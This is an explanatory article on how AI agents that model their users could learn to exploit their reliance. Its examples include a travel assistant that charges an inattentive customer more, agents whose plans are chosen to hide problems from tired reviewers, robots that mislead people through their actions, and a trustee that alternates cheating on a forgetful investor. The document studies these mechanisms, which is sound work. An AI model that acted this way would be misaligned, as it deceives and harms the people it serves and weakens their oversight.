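# AI agents that model human partners and could learn to exploit their reliance

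## What does it mean to exploit someone's reliance on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own actions. People use agents to write software, search records and book travel. An agent works better when it can predict what its user will ask for, what they will approve and what will annoy them. But an agent that can predict when someone will want an aisle seat may also be able to predict when they will not read the confirmation. Researchers in machine learning, human-computer interaction and game theory study whether agents learn to profit from such lapses.

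Suppose an operator scores its travel assistant by the commission on each booking that a customer accepts. One customer, Omar, opens every itinerary and compares prices, while another, Dana, has approved her last thirty trips without opening an itinerary. For a night in Lisbon, the assistant can offer two equally good rooms. One costs $150 and brings a $10 commission, and the other costs $190 and brings $20. Omar would notice the higher price and book elsewhere, but Dana would pay it. After enough trips, the assistant offers Omar the $150 room and Dana the $190 room. Nobody instructed it to overcharge careless customers, and it hasn't told Dana anything false.

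The example is invented, but Dana's habit is common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. Two of the six contained a planted error that the automatic checks missed. Participants failed to fix the error in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. One person interviewed before the experiment described checking a system's work at first, then letting it work unchecked once it had done well. Usage data show a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve every step automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience.

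None of this shows an agent taking advantage of someone's reliance, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how that could begin without anyone intending it. Tired reviewers approve plans that read smoothly. If a developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the system on them, the system can drift toward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. An agent that can predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could go further and choose its plans, explanations or timing to hide a problem. This is a position paper that argues for the mechanism without testing it, so experimental evidence has to come from elsewhere.

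### How an agent comes to have a model of a person

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions in each situation. In reinforcement learning, developers do not write the policy themselves. They define a reward, a number that the program receives after it acts, and the program adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, explain a simple method, Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one score for each action in each situation. Usually it takes the action with the highest score, and now and then it tries one at random. After each action it corrects the score:

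new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (reward + γ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience overwrites old. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The travel assistant considers only the commission on this trip if γ is zero, but if γ is close to one, it would give up a commission now if that made the customer approve more later.

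A human model is any representation, explicit or learned, that an agent uses to predict what a person will do. Some agents have an explicit component that estimates, say, a 5% chance that Dana will open her itinerary. The Q-learning version has no component that describes Dana. Instead, its score for "offer the $190 room" has risen for the situation "this customer opened none of the last thirty itineraries", and that score guides its choice as a prediction about her would. Learned models of this kind are hard to find from outside. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that language models and many reinforcement learning agents have only implicit models of the world, which researchers cannot easily extract.

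### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will serve their interests or perform well when they cannot be sure it will and have something to lose. Reliance is behavior, such as following the agent's advice, delegating to it or not checking its work. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes such as trust, then to intentions and finally to behavior. Other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

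People also sometimes rely on an agent without trusting it much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, reports that people who approve one request after another may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. The travel assistant's reward depends on what Dana does, so it doesn't need to estimate how she feels about it. A customer who distrusts the assistant but is too tired to check produces as much reward as a devoted one.

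Trust and reliance can each be too high or too low. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what a system can do, and distrust when it falls short. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In an experiment described in a Communications of the ACM column, a robot made mistakes while guiding people to a meeting room, and the experimenters then staged a fire alarm. The robot pointed away from the route people had taken in, contradicting the emergency exit sign. Ninety-five percent of participants followed the robot or stood by it, and most said afterwards that they thought it knew more than they did.

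Definitions of overreliance differ in what they compare an AI's output with. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), overreliance means accepting incorrect AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. That suits a medical diagnosis, which is right or wrong, but not Dana's room, which just costs $40 more than an equally good one. A broader definition that covers both cases is relying on an agent when its output is worse than the person's own judgment or other available help. This definition concerns what people do, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also insist in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. It applies case by case, so someone who always follows a very accurate system does well on average but still overrelies each time it errs.

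Overreliance in a given case doesn't make the person foolish, either. Checking takes time, and the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked less when the stakes were low or the system had a good record. If the assistant served Dana honestly for twenty trips, her decision to stop checking was reasonable given the evidence she had.

### Informing, steering, manipulating, exploiting

If the assistant shows Dana both rooms with their prices and leaves the choice to her, it informs her. Steering means choosing actions because of how they will change what a person believes or does, whether the change helps or harms them. If the assistant lists the cheaper room first because it predicts that Dana will pick whatever is at the top, it is steering her, even though she benefits.

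The word "because" can sound like a claim about a program's inner life. To avoid that, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system can be understood as planning for how its behavior affects some objective. One approach they discuss is to change the circumstances and see whether the behavior adapts. If Dana starts opening her itineraries and the assistant then goes back to the $150 room, its earlier choice depended on its prediction of what she would do.

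Manipulation steers a person by misinforming them or bypassing their judgment. The assistant manipulates Dana if it warns her that only one room is left when the hotel is half empty. True statements can manipulate too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent, real crashes. They also think manipulation probably has to be covert, because they count influence that a person sees as persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) offers a good counterexample, the guilt trip, which can be manipulative even when its target sees it plainly. Secrecy makes manipulation easier, but a definition that requires it leaves out some of the most familiar kinds.

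An agent exploits a person when it gains by acting on its model of them and they end up worse off than they would have been with an agent that did not use its model this way. An agent that offers Dana the $190 room because it expects her not to look is exploiting her, even though it tells no lie. An agent can also manipulate someone without exploiting them. If an assistant invents a shortage to hurry Dana into taking a real bargain, it manipulates her but leaves her better off.

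### Worse off than what?

Whether someone is worse off depends on what their situation is compared with. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. They then show how hard it is to choose the comparison. Comparing people with their own earlier state fails because people change anyway, often for the better. If they are instead compared with how they would be without the system, the question is what would have replaced it.

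To judge whether the assistant exploits Dana, the useful comparison is with an agent that has the same reward and the same rooms to offer but does not act on any model of the individual customer. Comparing it with having no assistant is too lenient. Booking the trip herself might take Dana an hour, so she could come out ahead with the assistant even at $190. A perfect assistant is too strict a benchmark because every honest mistake would count as exploitation.

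Suppose 30% of customers never look, and the rest reject the $190 room, which then earns the assistant nothing. An assistant that must treat everyone alike would earn an average of 0.3 × $20 = $6 per customer from the $190 room and $10 from the $150 room, so it offers everyone the cheaper one. The assistant with a human model charges Dana $40 more and earns an extra $10, which this benchmark counts as exploitation.

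Now suppose 70% of customers never look. Offering the more expensive room earns 0.7 × $20 = $14 on average, and the assistant without a human model offers it to everybody. Dana pays $190 with or without the human model, so adding the model does not exploit her. Omar gains from it because he now gets an offer he would accept. Dana still overpays because the commission favors expensive rooms whether or not the assistant can tell its customers apart. Another comparison is needed to show this, for instance with an assistant rewarded for the money its customers save.

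### The trust game

Economists study reliance between strangers with an experiment called the trust game. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports a version played by 7,236 people in six countries. An investor and a trustee each start with 10 units of money. The investor sends the trustee any amount *x* from 0 to 10, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee then returns any amount *y*, and the game ends. The investor finishes with 10 − *x* + *y*, and the trustee with 10 + 3*x* − *y*.

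Every unit returned costs the trustee a unit, so a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing. An investor who foresees this sends nothing. Each ends up with 10, although they would have had 40 to share if the investor had sent everything.

People do not play like that. Investors send about 50% of their money on average and trustees return roughly 37% of the gains, according to a review by Zheng and colleagues. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Kovacs and colleagues found that investors sent 60% and trustees returned 34%, though that 34% is a share of everything the trustee held, including the initial 10 units.

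Investors who trust a stranger in this game tend to come close to breaking even, and sometimes lose money. The money triples, so an investor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled sum, and a return of 37% is just above that. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that trustees in the original experiment returned about 90% of what investors had sent, slightly less than break-even. In the paper's own two experiments, trustees returned only 60% and 47%.

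The amount sent measures reliance, which only partly reflects trust. In Kovacs and colleagues' data, the best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in a game where the recipient had no decision to make, which suggests that generosity or a sense of fairness explains some of the amount sent. Johnson and Mislin found that the amount people send depends significantly on whether the counterpart is simulated, so the averages may not apply to AI agents.

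Many experiments repeat the game. In *It takes two*, a study of adolescents, the investor played ten rounds with the same trustee and received 20 units in each. Repetition changes the prediction, because the prospect of further play can make trust and repayment worthwhile even for selfish players, as *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* explains. Repeated play can have the same effect on learning programs. Zheng and colleagues describe simulations in which two Q-learning agents took turns in both roles and came to trust and repay each other when they gave weight to past experience (a small α) and future reward (a large γ).

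Dana's situation resembles the investor's. She invests by leaving bookings unchecked, the time she saves corresponds to the multiplication, and the assistant decides how much of the benefit she gets. A trustee with a good model of its investor could return just enough that the investor continues to send money, then keep everything in the last round. How well that works depends on how far ahead the investor thinks, and real people do not reason as perfectly as the selfish players assumed in the standard prediction.

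### Three conditions for exploitation

To exploit someone's reliance, an agent must be able to predict that person. If the assistant can't tell Dana from Omar, it has to make them the same offer. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that ordinary interaction logs contain some of the information needed to predict people. Participants who fixed a planted error had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and had left the keyboard idle for a larger share of that time. People also caught half of the errors that came straight after a visible failure (12 of 24), but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an agent could learn from it when a person is likely to miss a mistake.

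The agent must also be able to influence what the person believes or what happens to them. It could do this by making a choice on their behalf, sending a message, or choosing the order of a list or the timing of a request. If Dana's employer had required the assistant to book the cheapest suitable room, the assistant would have gained nothing from knowing her habits. Carroll and colleagues add that a longer planning horizon gives an agent more opportunities for influence, since some kinds of influence take many steps to work.

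Finally, the agent's reward must depart from the person's interests. According to Carroll and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to influence someone whenever a path runs from its action to its reward through that person's behavior. Here, the path runs from the offer to Dana's approval to the commission. Such a path is harmless when the reward tracks the person's interests. The column in Communications of the ACM proposes self-driving cars that recognize a distracted driver, which could help prevent overtrust. Such a car predicts the driver's inattention and acts on it, much as the travel assistant does with Dana's, but it makes the driver safer.

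Even with all three in place, exploitation may not occur. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never act on an incentive, because it has too little data or training, or because it has settled on a policy that is good enough. Dana's assistant has to try the $190 room on a customer like her at least once before that option's score can rise.

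## How do game theorists model people who do not play perfectly?

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. To reach one, players must always choose their best option given what they expect from the others, and their expectations must be correct.

Equilibrium can describe a real customer badly, as the example of Dana and her travel assistant shows. Suppose that opening an itinerary costs Dana $3 of her time, and that she books elsewhere for $150 whenever she sees a $190 room. If she never looked, the assistant would always offer the $190 room, so she would gain by looking. If she always looked, the assistant would never offer it, so looking would waste her time. In equilibrium, she looks just often enough to make the two rooms equally profitable for the assistant. The cheaper room earns it $10 whether or not she looks, and the $190 room earns it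 $20 only if she doesn't, so she must look half the time, at random. A customer who did this would have about a one in a billion chance of leaving thirty itineraries in a row unopened.

Researchers in behavioral game theory study bounded play, the choices of people who reason a limited number of steps, make errors or learn from recent experience. Their models assign a probability to each action a person might take in a given situation, so an AI agent could use any of them to model a human partner.

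### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), groups of 15 to 18 people each picked a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13. The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If everyone sees that, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either, and repeating this reasoning leads to the only equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0. None of the 67 people who played this version guessed 0 in the first round. Their average was 36.7, so the ideal guess was about 25, and a guess of 0 would have lost.

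In a level-k model, each player reasons one step further than the players they imagine facing. Level-0 players don't think about the others and pick at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3, so guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. Nearly half of Nagel's participants guessed close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth went further.

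It would be odd for a level-2 player to believe that everyone else is at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead let each player expect a mixture of all the people who reason less far. They assume that the share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three. Two-step players know the relative proportions of zero-step and one-step players but assume nobody else takes two or more steps. They therefore expect 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. Those players would guess 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 on average, so a two-step player guesses 26.7. A three-step player guesses 23.9, well above the 14.8 of a level-3 player, because the three-step player still accounts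 for random guessers. The whole population would average about 33.5.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for many groups, including German students (1.1), chief executives (1.0), portfolio managers (2.8) and game theorists (3.7). In another guessing game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled τ. How far people reason seems to depend on their training and on what they have to gain. The median of 60 estimates from other kinds of games was 1.55, and the economists suggested using 1.5 for new games.

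That suggestion has not held up well. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) pooled data from ten earlier studies and estimated τ at between 0.51 and 0.59. A τ of 0.55 means that 58% of people choose at random. Part of the disagreement may come from how the model treats mistakes. It assumes that everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning chooses perfectly given their beliefs, so it can explain a blunder only by counting the person as level 0.

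People make mistakes even when they don't need to predict anyone. If only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best guess whatever the other person does. In a two-player experiment by Camerer and colleagues, 24 students at Pasadena City College guessed 54.2 on average, and 24 students at the California Institute of Technology guessed 21.7.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

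People make more mistakes when mistakes are cheap. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this into game theory with a formula that statisticians use for noisy choices. In its common form, the logit, the probability of choosing option *a* is

P(a) = e^(λ × payoff of a) / (sum of e^(λ × payoff) over all options)

The precision λ measures how sensitive a person is to differences in payoff. Suppose two options pay 10 and 5, and λ is 0.2. The better option has a weight of e^(0.2 × 10) = 7.39 and the worse one has a weight of e^(0.2 × 5) = 2.72, so the person picks the better one 7.39 / 10.11 = 73% of the time. If the worse option paid 9, that would fall to 55%. With the original payoffs of 10 and 5, a λ of 0 would make the choice a coin flip, and a λ of 1 would raise the 73% to 99%.

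In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the others do, and the others make mistakes too. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) explains that in a quantal response equilibrium, players choose noisily but their beliefs match the noisy choices that result. This keeps Nash equilibrium's assumption that players have correct expectations but drops its assumption that they choose perfectly. In cognitive hierarchy models, players choose the best response to expectations that may be wrong.

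The same formula can describe Dana's checking. Let λ be 1 when payoffs are in dollars. If she thinks one itinerary in 40 overcharges her by $40, checking saves her $1 on average and takes $3 worth of her time, so she checks 12% of the time. If she thinks one in eight does, checking saves her $5 on average, and she checks 88% of the time. An agent with this model could work out how much less often she would check if it made her slightly less suspicious.

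The value of λ in this calculation can't be compared directly with values from laboratory studies. Multiplying every payoff by 100 changes the predicted choices unless λ is divided by 100, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to convert all their payoffs to cents before comparing studies. Someone's precision in a game worth a few cents may also be a poor predictor of how carefully they would handle a $190 booking.

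### Learning from past rounds

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Guesses fell, and one group's average went from 39.7 to 16.7. The most common guess stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, which suggests that people were not reasoning more deeply each time. Nagel found a simpler rule that fit better. After a losing guess, about 73% of changes were in the direction that would have helped in the round before.

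Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed a more general learning model in 1999, experience-weighted attraction. Each option *j* has a score, its attraction, which changes after every round *t*:

A_j(t) = [φ × N(t−1) × A_j(t−1) + w × payoff_j(t)] / N(t), where N(t) = ρ × N(t−1) + 1

The payoff is what the option earned in that round, or would have earned given what the others did. The weight *w* is 1 for the option the player chose and δ, a number between 0 and 1, for every other option. N measures how much past experience counts relative to the latest round. φ controls how quickly old attractions fade, and ρ controls how quickly old experience fades. The player then chooses with the logit formula, using attractions in place of payoffs.

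For example, suppose an investor in the trust game has two options, keeping 10 units or sending all 10. Both options' attractions start at 10, so the investor is equally likely to choose either. In this example φ, ρ and δ are all 0.5, λ is 0.2 and N starts at 2. With these values N stays at 2.

In the first round the investor sends the money and gets 16 back, so the attraction of sending rises to (10 + 16) / 2 = 13. Keeping the money would have left the investor with 10, but this counts only half because it didn't happen, so the attraction of keeping falls to (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5. The probability of sending is now 75%. Suppose the investor sends again and the trustee returns only 4. The attractions become 8.5 and 6.25, and the probability of sending drops to 61%. The investor has received 20 units over the two rounds, the same as from keeping the money both times, but is more likely to send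 than at the start.

The model includes simpler models as special cases. If δ is 0, players learn only from the payoffs they received. In the example, the score of the chosen option changes as it would in Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and no weight on the future. If δ is 1 and φ equals ρ, players in effect predict their partner's behavior from an average of past behavior that gives recent behavior more weight, and respond to that prediction.

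To learn from an option they didn't choose, people need to know what they would have gained from it. Investors can work this out because money they keep is always worth the same, but Dana can't because she never sees the $150 room that the assistant left out. Each time she leaves an itinerary unopened, she still gets a bed in Lisbon and sees no sign of the missing $40, so her experience gives her no reason to start checking.

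### Why trustees return anything

The models so far describe how well people pursue a payoff, and the examples have counted only money. Money alone does not explain how trustees behave in a trust game played once. Suppose level-0 trustees return a random share of the tripled money, half on average. A level-1 investor then sends all 10 units and expects 15 back. A level-1 trustee keeps everything, whatever the investor does, and a level-2 investor who foresees this sends nothing. Shallow reasoning can therefore explain why investors trust, but not why trustees return more than a third of the gains.

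Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt offered an explanation in 1999, that people dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, a player in a two-person game values an outcome at

own money − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the player is ahead)

When an investor sends all 10 units, the trustee holds 40 and the investor has nothing. Returning one unit costs the trustee 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β to the trustee. A trustee with a β of 0.6 therefore gains 0.2 from each unit returned and keeps returning units until both have 20, while a trustee with a β of 0.4 returns nothing. A mixture of such people could produce the averages seen in trust experiments, even though the model predicts that hardly anybody returns the average amount.

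Reciprocity is a separate motive from aversion to inequality. A reciprocal trustee rewards the investor for taking a risk, and would return less if the same money had arrived by chance. A trustee motivated only by aversion to inequality would return the same amount in both cases, because that motive depends only on how much each player has. Kovacs and colleagues' data suggested that generosity matters on the investor's side too.

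An agent that maximizes commissions has neither motive unless its developers include one in its reward. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, its α and β are both 0. People used to human trustees may expect more restraint than such an agent has reason to show.

### How well do the models predict?

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested models on 13,863 choices from 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to 90% of the games and scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the remaining 10%. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium assigned zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. Even after the researchers added a chance of random play to avoid this, equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioral model on all but two of the data sets.

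Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, was the most accurate of the established models. It combines the two main ideas about bounded play, since its players reason up to two steps and choose noisily at each. But its accuracy did not confirm its account of how people think, because its best-fitting parameter values were hard to reconcile with what the parameters were supposed to mean, and a simpler model based on cognitive hierarchy with noisy choices predicted better.

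All of these models assume that level-0 players choose at random. In 2016 Jason Hartford, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown replaced that assumption with a neural network, GameNet, which learns level-0 behavior from data. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) describe GameNet as the state of the art for games played once with simultaneous choices, and show that its level 0 is flexible enough to represent strategic reasoning. GameNet's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people divide into unthinking players and more thoughtful ones who respond to them.

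The largest test comes from Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 games with two options per player and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. They also trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each option. A model's completeness is its improvement over random guessing, as a percentage of the network's improvement over random guessing.

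| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, noisy choices and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, with separate beliefs about how noisy others are | 86% |
| Two steps, with a neural network setting both noise levels for each game | 96% |
| As above, with a network also setting the mix of reasoning levels | 97% |

Most of the improvement over equilibrium in predicting people's choices comes from a few simple assumptions, and different versions of them fit the data almost equally well. In a preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), quantal response equilibrium scored 76.5%, the same as a two-step model with noisy choices, so an agent built on either would predict about equally well.

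The jump to 96% comes from letting the amount of noise vary between games. People responded less sharply to payoffs in games that were harder to work out. The researchers built an index of complexity from features of the payoffs, such as how many steps of reasoning it takes to find the equilibrium, and tested it on 1,008 new people and 500 new games. People took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored higher, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). If the same holds for travel bookings, an assistant that chooses how complicated an offer looks also influences how well the customer judges it.

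Completeness compares a model's predictions with those of another model, the benchmark, and both predict the share of a crowd that picks each option. A completeness of 97% therefore doesn't mean that a model predicts 97% of choices. In the preprint, the unrestricted network explained about 92% of the variation in those shares. If 70% of customers accept an offer, a model that predicts 70% is perfect by this measure, even if it can't tell which customers will accept.

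*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language model of the same name that predicts a person's next choice in a psychology experiment from the instructions and that person's earlier choices. The researchers built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur was better than existing cognitive models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as a foundation model of human cognition.

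Critics dispute that description more than the predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur reproduces behavior without proposing any mechanism behind it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls its performance remarkable but argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that it works as their minds do. An agent that needs only forecasts can ignore these objections as long as the forecasts are right. But when the agent's own actions put people in situations unlike any in the experiments, it is hard to predict where a model without a known mechanism will fail. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) concludes that machine learning predicts human decisions better than psychological theories when it has enough data, but that adding theory would probably make its predictions even better.

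### Trust that builds up over time

The best scores above come from games between strangers. Zhu and colleagues gave participants a new opponent for every game and withheld results until the end to keep reputations from forming. Wright and Leyton-Brown left learning models out of their comparison. Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response can describe Dana's first booking, but nothing in them changes between the first and the thirty-first. A modeler has to supply her new beliefs separately, so these models don't explain how those beliefs form, which is most of what there is to explain about trust.

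Fairness models also don't describe how people learn whether a partner is reliable. An investor with a fixed dislike of inequality has the same preferences after ten rounds with an honest partner as before the first. Reciprocity does respond to a partner's past actions, but repaying a kindness is different from judging whether the partner will be reliable next time.

Experience-weighted attraction keeps a record of how well actions paid, but not of what the partner is like. If a trustee returns little because the experimenter confiscated most of the money, the attraction of sending falls as much as it would after a betrayal, though a person who knew the reason would probably forgive the trustee. The model also has no rule for a change of partner, such as when Dana's employer replaces the assistant with another company's.

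The model also has only one rate of forgetting, so it has difficulty producing both long-standing trust and a brief scare. The people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were more alert straight after a visible failure, but a single correct task was enough to undo this. Fast forgetting could produce that pattern, but it would also erase most of the partner's record. If half of each score fades every round, everything older than five rounds carries about 3% of the weight, and a partner with thirty good rounds is hardly distinguishable from one with five. Slow forgetting would preserve the long record, but then a single failure would barely change the scores.

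Neural networks can learn such patterns without anybody specifying them. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, Kolumbus and Noti (2019) trained networks to predict each player's next move in games the networks had not seen. The networks predicted more accurately than established behavioral models, though they also needed information about the payoffs when they had only a short sequence of moves. An agent that has watched someone for months has a much longer sequence. But such a network predicts moves without necessarily representing trust, so it may not reveal whether a person relies on the agent out of confidence, habit or fatigue.

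The learning investor in the example also never looks ahead. Real investors might send a small amount first to test a trustee, or stop sending shortly before the last round because they expect to lose the money then. The learning investor does not consider that the trustee may have returned 16 units in the first round to get more in the second, a tactic economists call strategic teaching.

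## Why does an accurate model of a partner create a reason to mislead them?

An agent that can predict how a person will react to each of its actions can also search for the action that produces the reaction it needs. Often that action is honest, but the search does not favor honesty, and sometimes a misleading action works better. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes deception from lying. A program can lie without any idea how its audience will respond, because a lie only requires a message with an accepted meaning. To deceive, the program needs a model of how the audience interprets messages, though it can do so without lying.

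### A robot that carries too few plates

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives a small example in which a robot misleads a person without saying anything. The two are setting a table over two rounds. In each round, either can bring up to two plates, but they can't both carry at once. Each plate on the table at the end adds 1 to both their payoffs. Carrying *u* plates in a round subtracts θ × u² from the carrier's payoff, where θ represents effort and is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both values of θ. The person knows only their own and thinks the robot's is much more likely to be low than high.

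A robot gains 2 − 4θ from carrying two plates and 1 − θ from carrying one, so a straightforward robot brings two whenever its θ is below 1/3. With a θ of 0.2, it brings two plates in both rounds while the person rests. The robot ends up with 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the person with 4.

Suppose the robot brings only one plate in the first round. A trusting person, in Losey and Sadigh's sense, assumes that the robot acts as if everyone knew its effort cost. They conclude that θ is at least 1/3, and their average estimate becomes 0.43. They expect little more from the robot, so they bring two plates themselves in the second round. The robot gives up 0.4 in the first round and gains 0.8 in the second.

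A rational person also considers which robots would benefit from this trick. A robot that brings one plate and then rests earns 3 − θ if the person falls for it, while a robot that carries everything earns 4 − 8θ, so the trick benefits any robot with θ above 1/7. A single plate is therefore weak evidence of a high cost. The rational person's estimate is only 0.22, which is too low for them to carry anything, so the robot does best by bringing all four plates.

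| Person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, expects a low cost | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, expects a low cost | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, thinks any cost from 0 to 1.5 equally likely | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The last row shows that the trick can work even on a rational person. Someone who knows very little about the robot allows for the trick but still estimates its cost at 4/7 after seeing one plate, and carries two plates, just as the trusting person does.

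The robot's reward has no term for deception. To plan against a trusting person, Losey and Sadigh include the person's belief in the description of the situation, along with the number of plates on the table. The robot then has an ordinary planning problem with a single decision-maker, in which the person is another thing its actions can influence. Engineers call such a system underactuated because the robot controls part of it only indirectly.

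Misleading someone in this way doesn't always hurt or exploit them. In a simulation, Losey and Sadigh had a robot and a simulated person push a table toward a goal. A robot that planned around the person's trust began by pulling the table the wrong way. The person took this as a sign that the robot cared little about the goal and pushed harder. Both did better than with a robot that acted as if the person already knew its objective. One likely reason is that the simulated people started out greatly underestimating the robot's dislike of effort, putting it at about 0.1 when it averaged 5, so the misleading pull moved their estimate toward the truth.

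In the same simulation, the robot's model of the human was wrong for some people, who never changed their estimate whatever the robot did. Pulling the table backward to influence them was wasted effort, and the robot could do worse than one that hadn't tried to influence anybody.

Losey and Sadigh also tested ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. In five trials the robot always helped. In the other five it first tipped the pendulum over so that the person would take charge. People did more of the work in those trials, but the pendulum spent less time upright. The robot's goal in both cases was to keep the pendulum upright. On a seven-point scale, people rated their agreement that the robot wanted this at 3.45 when it tipped the pendulum first and 5.60 when it always helped. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.05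 and 5.45).

The intended use is benign, since rehabilitation robots that help too much can leave patients passive. Because the researchers wrote the tipping rule by hand, the experiment is evidence only that such actions can mislead people. The evidence that a planner would choose them comes from the plate and table examples.

### Ten rounds with a forgetful investor

When a partnership lasts longer, the reason to mislead also depends on what the partner remembers. In an invented trust game, for example, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and sends some of them to a trustee. The money sent triples, and the trustee returns either half of it or nothing. The investor sends 12 units in the first round. After that, the investor sends 20 if the trustee returned half in the previous round and 4 if the trustee returned nothing. The trustee knows this rule and wants only money.

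| Trustee's policy | Trustee earns | Investor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never return anything | 144 | 152 |
| Always return half | 288 | 296 |
| Return half until the last round, then nothing | 318 | 266 |
| Return nothing in every second round, starting with round 2 | 342 | 114 |

No other sequence of returns earns the trustee more than alternating between keeping the whole pot and sharing it equally. Keeping all of a 60-unit pot earns the trustee 30 units more than sharing it. The investor then sends only 4 units in the next round, so the trustee earns 6 instead of 30. But returning 6 units in that round fully restores the investor's trust, so every two rounds the trustee earns 6 units more than it would by always sharing. The investor ends up with far less than the 200 units they would have kept by never sending anything.

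A trustee that couldn't predict the investor's reactions would have no reason to return anything, and both players would do badly, as in the first row of the table. A model of the investor therefore makes honesty profitable before it makes cheating profitable. A trustee that cheats only at the end leaves the investor 114 better off than in the first row. The alternating trustee exploits the investor by leaving them 38 worse off than in that row.

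Suppose the investor sends 4 for two rounds, rather than one, after an unfair return. Cheating once and then waiting for trust to recover earns the trustee 60 + 6 + 6 = 72 over three rounds, while three fair rounds earn it 90. Cheating is then profitable only in the last round, when the investor has no chance to respond. The trustee's best policy now earns it 318. Remembering an unfair return for one more round more than doubles the investor's earnings, from 114 to 266, even though the trustee is as selfish and well informed as before.

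The trustee needs to know which investor it faces. If it alternates against the one with the longer memory, and each unfair return starts another two rounds of distrust, it earns only 150. A trustee that is unsure about the investor's memory may do better to be fair until the end, and it has more reason to alternate as its model of the human improves. Real people may resemble the forgetful investor. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one correct task after a visible failure was enough to make programmers less vigilant.

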